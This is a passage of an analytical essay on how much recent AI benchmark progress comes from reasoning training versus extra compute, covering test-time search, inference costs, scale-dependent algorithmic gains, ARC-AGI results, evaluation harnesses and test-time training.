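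They also cut the distilled model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. As they allowed it fewer reasoning tokens, its accuracy fell towards that of the conventional model. These results resemble the invented example, in which the new method needs long answers to show most of its advantage. Cutting off the chain probably exaggerates the effect, though, because a model trained to be brief would organise its answer differently. The distilled model had also learned from the much larger R1, so its advantage may come from mathematical knowledge as well as better use of tokens. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained verifier might let conventional models close more of the gap.

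The result changes when a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o nearly matched o1 on the easy route-planning problems that Balachandran and colleagues used. Crediting the extra attempts first would leave almost none of the gain on those problems to attribute to reasoning training.

They also compared the best reasoning model's average score with the weakest model's score when it had five attempts and a perfect verifier. The gap on GPQA Diamond was only 3.5 percentage points, and they conclude that simpler training might have achieved similar results. This is weak evidence, because five random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time, and the best reasoning models averaged 76% to 78%. Problems with open-ended answers are more informative. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly, Claude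 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.9% with one attempt and o3-mini scored 96.1%. Five attempts with a perfect verifier added only 10 to 15 points for most models, too little to close that 83-point gap.

The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics is the clearest reversal of the invented example. The base model matched the trained model when both had 256 attempts and a perfect verifier, so the method added about 10 points if counted before the extra attempts and nothing if counted after them. With majority voting instead of a perfect verifier, the base model scored below even the trained model's single attempt.

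A theoretical argument helps explain why the verifier matters so much. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes test-time search and reinforcement learning as "two ways of paying for the same posterior", meaning the same improved distribution of answers. In the standard version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal probability of an answer y is proportional to

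p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the original model's probability for the answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is right 10% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Correct answers then become about 7.4 times as likely relative to wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 45%.

Search can produce exactly the same distribution without changing the model. It keeps every correct answer and a random 1 in 7.4 of the wrong ones, so it needs about 4.5 attempts for each answer it keeps. But search needs the reward for each attempt at a user's question, while training needs it only for practice problems. The trained model can then apply what it has learned to questions whose answers can't be checked automatically.

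Even with a large budget, the new method's score depends on how it uses the tokens. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), researchers switched off a reasoning model's thinking stage, sampled several short answers and checked them automatically. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, this solved 36.4% of the problems with about a quarter as many tokens as a single attempt with full thinking, which solved 34.8%. A line like Ord's, which tracks only a single chain of reasoning as it lengthens, can therefore understate what the trained model could do with a given number of tokens.

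### Does better performance require ever more expensive answers?

The division matters commercially because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for 94.7% of the cost in the median test of a reasoning model. Ord warns that if most future progress comes from longer reasoning, each improvement will raise the price of an answer.

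Ryan Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a larger task. Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If a later model does a ten-hour task for $60, the cost is ten times as large but still 5% of the human cost, and developers could keep making that kind of progress. If the ten-hour task costs $600, the share rises to 50%, and a few more such increases would make the model more expensive than a person.

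Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, except for some of the advances behind gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. His charts use invented data to illustrate the argument, so they don't test it. The distinction doesn't affect Ord's analysis of Claude, because the older and newer models answered the same questions, so the tasks did not get larger.

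Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) has some real data on longer tasks, taken from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the cost of completing a task by the number of hours it takes a person, which amounts to the comparison with human cost that Greenblatt recommends.

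At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 for each hour the work would take a human, and o3 cost about $40. A software engineer cost $120 an hour. Models became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and completed the work only half the time.

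Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which is evidence against Greenblatt's guess. The evidence is limited because the chart included few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. A similar METR chart, which includes more models and measures tokens instead of dollars, also shows that models with longer horizons tended to use more computation. A pricing error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although tokens from different models don't cost the same.

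These figures describe models when they were new, and the price of a given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost more. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates in general, an answer that costs 30 times as much as before would fall to the old price in about one and a half to two years.

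Developers contribute to the fall by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, improving the software that runs them and buying better chips. The token count therefore doesn't measure only progress in reasoning training, though it suggests that some of the computation in early reasoning models was avoidable. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models may never be good at general agentic work. Small distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use, which may make the fall in cost look faster than it is.

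Cheaper answers weaken the forecast that users will keep paying the extra cost, but they don't undermine Ord's split for the models he studied. Users satisfied with last year's performance can pay much less, though always using the most capable model may still be expensive.

### Do better methods gain more at larger scale?

All these estimates treat the method's contribution as the same at every scale of pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from earlier advances in pre-training depended on scale. Extrapolating from small experiments and adding estimates from other research, they calculated that algorithms improved efficiency about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a model trained with the compute of a large 2023 run, but perhaps only about 20-fold for a tiny run of 10^16 arithmetic operations.

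Most of the difference comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which gave an estimated 352x gain at the 2023 scale. Another 3.7x came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. A few old discoveries becoming more valuable as compute budgets grow may therefore explain much of what looks like a steady stream of new algorithms.

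Here too, how much credit a method gets depends on whether it is counted before or after the extra compute. The apparent gain from switching to the Transformer grows from modest to enormous as the compute budget increases. The gains from different methods can also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes in the paper's small-scale experiments gives a predicted total of 21.7x, but together the changes produced only 7.9x.

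The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever larger compute budgets and invent nothing new. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over a simpler Transformer doesn't grow at all if that advantage is a constant factor of two, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

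The exact totals are very uncertain because they extrapolate about five orders of magnitude from experiments with tiny networks. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% can lower the 3,360x estimate to 485x or raise it to 35,860x, even when the curves still fit the small-scale measurements. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest contributors across that range, so the finding that gains grow with scale is more reliable than the estimates of how large they are.

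This complicates a comparison by Epoch AI's Ho and Berg, who wrote that the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on the benchmarks they used. A 10x gain is slightly larger than the Transformer's 7.9x advantage at one of the easier targets in the small experiments, but much smaller than the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the compute budgets of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, whereas Ho and Berg measured benchmark scores.

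Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only through 2023 and exclude reasoning training, so their results can't show whether the gain from reasoning training also grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that it probably does. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models tend to level off at lower scores. DeepSeek's early failures with small models fit this argument, as do the chess experiments in which more pre-training made reinforcement learning more effective.

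That evidence is still indirect. Forethought points out that nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training changes with compute. It says this would be difficult partly because reasoning training comes after many other stages, any of which could affect the result. The greatest value of reasoning training may also lie in improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, for which researchers have no agreed measure. Some methods become less useful at scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text helped on small budgets but lost its advantage on large ones.

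If the gain from reasoning training grows with pre-training compute, Epoch AI's figure of 10x applies to models about the size of GPT-4o and would be too low for larger ones. The larger pre-training run would then account for part of any further gain, even if the reasoning method stayed the same.

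## What does the record on the ARC-AGI puzzles show?

Epoch AI could express the gain from reasoning as a multiple of pre-training compute because conventional models had already improved steadily on its three benchmarks. Those models had made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which makes the puzzles a good case for examining whether the older methods could have matched the newer ones with more compute.

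### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of ARC Prize, introduced the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the rule might complete a pattern, move objects as if they were falling, or remove everything except the largest structure. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

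The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old solutions should help very little. Chollet distinguishes skill, the ability to solve familiar problems, from intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar ones. In an article on the news site The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He thinks a larger pre-training run mostly adds skill. His evidence is that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on the puzzles, while people consistently score above 95%.

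GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although ARC Prize says that simply enumerating small programs could have solved up to 50% of the puzzles years earlier. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reprints a list of scores from ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop that includes OpenAI's reasoning models, with GPT-4 at 2% and o1-preview at 21%.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview was smaller than the difference between these figures, because they come from different sets of puzzles. GPT-4o's 5% is from the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, and o1-preview's 21% is from the easier public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports both models' scores on both sets.

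| Model | Public set | Semi-private set | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, nearly matched o1-preview on these puzzles in a fraction of the time. The first reasoning model therefore failed the counterfactual test here, because a better conventional model could do about as well.

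### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt had already raised GPT-4o's score substantially without changing its weights. In his 2024 experiment, the model wrote 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, and ordinary software ran them on the solved examples to find those that produced the correct grids. This method scored 43%. When he varied the number of programs, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of that number. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI's chart for o1 had the same shape.

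Some people then argued that this was scaling, because the model stayed the same and only the number of attempts grew. ARC Prize objected that any brute-force search produces such a curve. It estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, nearly 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. It also pointed out that people consider only a handful of possible solutions.

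Commentators also disagreed about how much of the intellectual work was Greenblatt's. He had optimised the procedure carefully, and it would have done much worse otherwise. But it would not have worked at all without GPT-4o, which was the product of an enormous amount of research.

Both the scaling view and the objection seem right about part of the result. Larger pre-training runs had scored far below 43%, so extra attempts achieved what pre-training had not. But enumeration without a language model could score as well, so the score alone is not evidence of a new ability. GPT-4o added generality, because it used what it had learned about programming instead of hand-written grid operations. The method still depended on the solved examples, which let Greenblatt reject most wrong programs with almost no compute.

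### What the o3 preview's two budgets show

The o3 preview scored 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024, far above Greenblatt's results. Chollet took this as proof that "architecture is everything". He wrote for ARC Prize that a conventional language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, so it fails when a puzzle needs a new combination of them. He guessed that o3 built such combinations by searching through chains of thought, using a second model to identify the promising ones.

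The word "architecture" goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the preview worked. Chollet also believed that such a system depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts. A month later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned long reasoning without those labelled examples, using an existing base model. R1-Zero's training method does not explain o3's score, though, since ARC Prize measured only 15.8% for R1.

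The rival interpretation is that the two scores are points on a single curve of score against compute. The token counts that ARC Prize published support this for the difference between the two scores. The small run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, and the large run used 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples each. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the preview made more attempts in the large run but did not think longer on each one. The extra 11.8 points, about 5 for each tenfold increase in compute, therefore came from repeated sampling and whatever procedure chose among the results.

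The 75.7% score is harder to attribute to more compute. The preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle across six samples. Greenblatt's 2,048 programs would have used more than that unless they averaged fewer than about 160 tokens each, which is very short for a program that solves one of these puzzles. So the preview probably wrote fewer tokens than GPT-4o while scoring 33 points higher. Each token may have taken more computation to produce, but the result is still fairly good evidence that sampling from GPT-4o was no substitute for the newer model.

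The comparison with o1 is less conclusive. Ord wrote for Forethought that even the small o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and the large run used more than a thousand times as much. If accuracy fell by 5 points with each tenfold cut in compute, the o3 preview would still score near 70% on a tenth of the small run's budget, far above o1's 25% to 32%. But the small run used only six samples per puzzle, so a tenfold cut would also require shorter chains of thought, and OpenAI has published nothing about how much that would reduce accuracy.

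Training on the public puzzles could also explain some of the gap. At the time, a large ensemble of small competition systems, which often train on each puzzle, could score 81% on a separate private set. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 therefore did not require any new method OpenAI had developed.

Ord also warned that the preview made progress look faster than it was. He assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take five years, so OpenAI had shown in 2024 what would be affordable around 2030. Some prices fell much faster. By April 2025, according to The Decoder, o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents a puzzle, while a similar result with o1-pro had cost roughly eleven dollars a puzzle.

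Prices are a rough guide to computation, however. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize used other models' rates to estimate its cost. The same tokens in the small run cost $200 a puzzle at o1-pro's rates and $26 at o3-pro's.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes: a different model, less test-time compute, tuning for chat and products, and no direct training on ARC-AGI. The released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

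At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that score because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. The high-effort result that ARC Prize later published was lower, at 60.8%, and cost 50 cents a puzzle.

Several things changed between the preview and the released model, so the 15-point drop from the preview's smaller run is not a measure of how much training on the puzzles helped the preview. The released model is still better evidence for OpenAI's method than the preview. It cost little to run and scored about six times as high as GPT-4.5 with no direct ARC-AGI training, although it had probably seen some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize thought larger base models or ordinary chains of thought could not easily explain such a result, and speculated that better sampling or optimisation might.

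By the counterfactual test, o3 probably did something that pre-training could not have done with any budget available at the time. Only OpenAI can say whether that was a new method or a much longer run of o1's training.

### ARC-AGI-2 went from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to interpret symbols. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort for $1.22 a puzzle and 2.9% at medium effort for $2.52. Claude Opus 4 had the best result in ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, 8.6% at $1.93 a puzzle. ARC Prize took the uniformly poor scores as a sign that all the reasoning systems shared the same limitations and that new ideas were needed.

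The limitations did not last long. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model, at a slightly higher cost than the earlier leaders. In September OpenAI reported its own measurement of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Longer thinking by an unchanged model does not seem to explain the rise in scores. Doubling the amount spent per puzzle on o3 added one point. Raising Claude Opus 5 from high to maximum effort added 2.1 points on ARC-AGI-2 and none on ARC-AGI-1, where its score stayed at 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes the same levelling off in reasoning systems generally. Scores also level off as they approach 100%, so the Opus result is weak evidence about harder puzzles, and nobody has published a run of o3 on ARC-AGI-2 with thousands of samples.

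The improvement must then have come mostly from how developers trained the newer models, and the counterfactual test is inconclusive here. Between o3 and Claude Opus 5, developers may have changed the size of the base model, the amount of reinforcement learning, the algorithm and the practice problems, but they have not published enough to separate the effects of these changes. A developer could settle much of the question by running o3's training recipe with the compute used to train a 2026 model.

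Practice on similar puzzles is one plausible cause, because it works so well on a small scale. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million weights on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, using a design that preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids. With two attempts per puzzle, the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, roughly double Claude Opus 4's score, though the two may not have been tested on the same puzzles. The model fails the generality test, since its designers built in the structure of the grids. Its results also show that specialised training can produce a high score with very little compute, so a high score doesn't prove that a system used a lot of it.

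### Games instead of grids

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are games without instructions. A system has to explore, discover what its actions do, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so blind guessing now lowers the score. This answers part of Pfister and Jud's objection that ARC-AGI rewards massive trial and error.

Early scores were close to zero. The results below come from the semi-private games, with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model in a test. Here it gives the model the state of the game, sends the model's actions back to the game, and controls what the model can see of its own past.

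| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The test conditions changed slightly between scores. The first two scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize tested the next Claude model, it rewrote the standard prompt to invite models to carry information forward from one action to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that would have cost an estimated $40,000. A small part of the later progress may therefore come from the new prompt.

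Anthropic has not explained the jump to 30.2%. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. That result is consistent with targeted training but does not prove it.

Brute force does not easily explain Astra's result. In the run that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares with human play, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It kept compact notes on the rules of each game, the positions of objects and the moves it planned. It may have searched extensively in its reasoning before it acted, but it could do so only after working out how the game behaved. The games are deterministic, which makes planning easier than in most real situations.

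OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the model's results on professional work and coding but gives no ARC-AGI score.

### Is a harness a method or more computation?

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, and the score rose to 99.9%. The table gives ARC Prize's scores at each level of reasoning effort and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

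| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

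TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had discovered the effect two months earlier with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%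 to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

These changes made the runs cheaper, and a tester switches them on or off instead of increasing them by degrees, so they do not fit the description of a compute axis. Spending more with the standard harness did not match their effect. Astra's most expensive run with that harness cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while the adapter with no extra reasoning scored 96.7% for less than half that. Within the range ARC Prize tested, the changes pass the counterfactual test as a method.

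The adapter is a modest method, however, because it mostly lets the model keep what it has already worked out. OpenAI trains its models to retain their reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they weren't trained to handle. On that view, the adapter removes a handicap. ARC Prize answers that a general system should manage with notes it chooses for itself, and that an identical interface allows fair comparisons between companies. The standard harness is suited to comparing models, while the adapter is suited to finding out what customers can achieve with Astra.

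Chollet excludes methods that build in knowledge of the benchmark, much as the generality test does. According to The Decoder, he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction count as general settings because they contain nothing about the games.

The harness's share of the progress from Sol to Astra depends on which change is counted first, as with reasoning and longer answers. The score rose 92 points, from 7.8% for Sol with the standard harness to 99.9% for Astra with the adapter. If the model changes first, it adds 55 points and the harness adds 37. If the harness changes first and adds the same 25 points that Sol gained on the public games, the new model adds the other 67. The model therefore accounts for 60% to 73% of the rise. That share includes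 everything OpenAI changed in training, including compute, data and algorithms, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed.

For Claude Opus 5, the harness may matter far more. Strands Agents says it measured a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source harness, and TNW reports that the model also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. If those results are comparable with ARC Prize's, a better harness added about 70 points for a model that scored less than half as much as Astra under standard conditions. Astra's near-perfect score would then be weak evidence of what its training added.

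Some harnesses supply more than memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had neither code nor scratch paper. Tools written by the model make it even harder to separate method from computation. The programs run conventional search, a long-established way to use computation, but no human chose the search or supplied it with information about the maze.

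## Is test-time training a different case?

Most of the small systems that did well on the ARC-AGI puzzles used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle before the model answers. The contest winners among them used 10 to 20 cents of computation per puzzle and beat much larger models, at least for a while. But their designers built in knowledge of the puzzles, so the systems pass the counterfactual test more easily than the generality test.

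### The procedure on one puzzle

Suppose a puzzle shows three solved pairs of grids, A, B and C, and asks for the output that goes with a fourth grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model on such puzzles as follows:

1. Leave out one pair at a time. With C hidden, A and B become the examples and C the question. Three pairs give three practice puzzles, or six if the two examples appear in both orders.
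2. Rotate, reflect and recolour whole practice puzzles to make more. The eight ways to turn or flip a square would make 48 out of six. The researchers used at most 250 for each puzzle.
3. Train briefly on the practice puzzles. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.
4. Give the model the real question in several rotated and reflected versions, then undo the transformation on each answer.
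5. Take a vote and submit the two most common answers, since the rules allow two attempts.
6. Discard the added weights and start the next puzzle from the original model.

This is ordinary training on examples with known answers. The system never needs the puzzle's real answer or a description of its rule.

The technique comes from image recognition. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pictures unlike those in the training data. The network learned to classify images and to predict how far an image had been rotated, according to *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026). A new picture has no class label, but the system can rotate it by a known angle and train the network to predict that angle. This training also adjusts the parts of the network that classify images.

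### What the weight updates added

In an experiment on 80 puzzles, a Llama model with 1 billion weights solved 29 after test-time training, about six times as many as before. It solved 16 fewer without the rotations and other transformations, 11 fewer when it trained on single pairs instead of whole practice puzzles, and 7 fewer when it used one adapter for all puzzles. A model with 3 billion weights did no better than the 1-billion model once both had trained on each puzzle, so in this range test-time training made up for the difference in size.

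On all 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the procedure raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%. It reached 53.0% when applied to a model from another research group, and 61.9% in combination with a system that writes programs. The average person scores 60.2%. The combined system's score dropped to 47.5% on the semi-private set. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 chip.

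These gains combine the effects of training and voting. Cole and Osman (2025) separated the two effects in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, using their own system, whose early versions introduced test-time training to ARC-AGI in 2023. Voting over transformed versions of each puzzle multiplied accuracy on the private set by 2.6, and training on each puzzle multiplied it by a further 3.

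Akyürek and colleagues also tried the procedure on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks to which grid transformations such as rotation and recolouring do not apply. With ten examples per task, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The basic method therefore works without knowledge specific to grids, but the gain was much smaller. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on one task, evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation. Here the model answered without a chain of thought, and a few weight updates did not make up for its absence.

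### The ARC Prize competitions

ARC Prize's annual contests limit the hardware and forbid internet access, so entrants cannot call a commercial model.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Hardware | One P100 chip for up to 12 hours | Four L4 chips |
| Compute cost per puzzle | About $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Winner | the ARChitects, 53.5% | NVARC, 24.0% |

In 2024 another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The record a year earlier had been 33%. Both teams used test-time training. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights scored above 11%.

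The organisers also ran a second leaderboard that allowed about 1,000 times as much compute. Its best score was 53.6%, almost the same as the winner's, and the organisers suggested that beating the benchmark might not need massive compute. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because different teams used different methods on the two leaderboards. It shows that the entrants with more compute had not found a way to benefit from it. OpenAI found one within weeks, with its o3 preview.

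The 2025 winner came from NVIDIA, which says its team fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model that outperformed "far larger, more expensive models". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry as an extension of the ARChitects' method with heavy use of synthetic puzzles.

The low cost per puzzle in the contest figures covers only the final run, so it understates the total cost of these systems. The ARChitects started from a model with 8 billion weights that someone else had paid to pre-train. Making practice puzzles can also take a lot of work and computation beforehand. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 programs for generating puzzles, then fine-tuned their model on those puzzles before any test-time training.

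The 2026 contest again set a target of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within its hardware limits, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, this is the benchmark's last year in the contest, so the top score wins the grand prize even if it falls short of the target.

### Networks that never saw the internet

A few systems avoid the hidden compute of pre-training a language model. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values, and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that a short description must capture the rule. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

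The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, which attracted more attention, refines its answer repeatedly using two connected modules that update at different speeds. ARC Prize found that the repeated refinement contributed a lot to the model's success, but that the two-module hierarchy contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well.

Its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), keeps the refinement but uses a single network with 7 million weights. The network holds a draft answer and numerical working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to revise the answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The second score was about the same as Claude Opus 4's, although the two models may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

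TRM's published score comes from a favorable setup, because its main training run included the solved examples from the test puzzles. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) kept the test puzzles out of that run and trained on each one separately. Using only the official ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they compared TRM with VARC, an 18-million-weight network that treats the grids as images.

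| | TRM | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without training on other puzzles | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| Best score with it | 37.5% | 40.0% |

VARC learned most of what it needed from the examples in each test puzzle. TRM depended much more on earlier practice with other puzzles.

The same experiments show that spending more compute on test-time training can raise scores. Showing a network the practice examples about 20 times as often improved its score in every comparison, by a median of 5.4 points for TRM and 6.1 for VARC. That is between 4 and 5 points for each tenfold increase, close to what the o3 preview gained from extra samples. Test-time training on all 400 puzzles took 10 to 18 GPU-hours at the low setting and about 150 to 200 at the high one. Two settings with one run each are too few to tell whether the gains would continue with more training.

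### Did general models overtake them?

The 2024 contest is strong evidence that the method mattered. A model much smaller than GPT-4o, but trained on each puzzle, scored ten times as high as GPT-4o at a cost of ten cents a puzzle. Larger pre-training runs had barely helped, so test-time training passes the counterfactual test.

But the designers knew that rotating or recolouring a puzzle produces another valid puzzle, and they used this in training and voting. According to the bitter lesson, as computation grows, general methods will overtake systems that rely on such built-in knowledge. The table compares these systems with general models, whose scores come from the semi-private sets.

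| System | Date | Benchmark | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | about $0.10 |
| o3 preview, smaller run | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 to $200 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | about $0.05 |
| o3 as released, high effort | 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | mid-2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
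| NVARC | November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

The prediction held at larger budgets. The first general model to beat the ARChitects cost at least 260 times as much per puzzle, and the released o3 beat them at about five times their cost. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro beat NVARC at four times the cost. By mid-2026, general models scored above 90%, far higher than any contest entry.

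At roughly equal budgets, these results favour the specialised systems. On ARC-AGI-1, the nearest comparison is o4-mini, which scored less than half as high as the ARChitects at half the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4 scored about a third as high as NVARC and cost almost ten times as much. This advantage may not have lasted. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's general estimate, Gemini 3 Pro's 31% would have cost 20 cents within a year, though the specialised systems could also have improved in that time.

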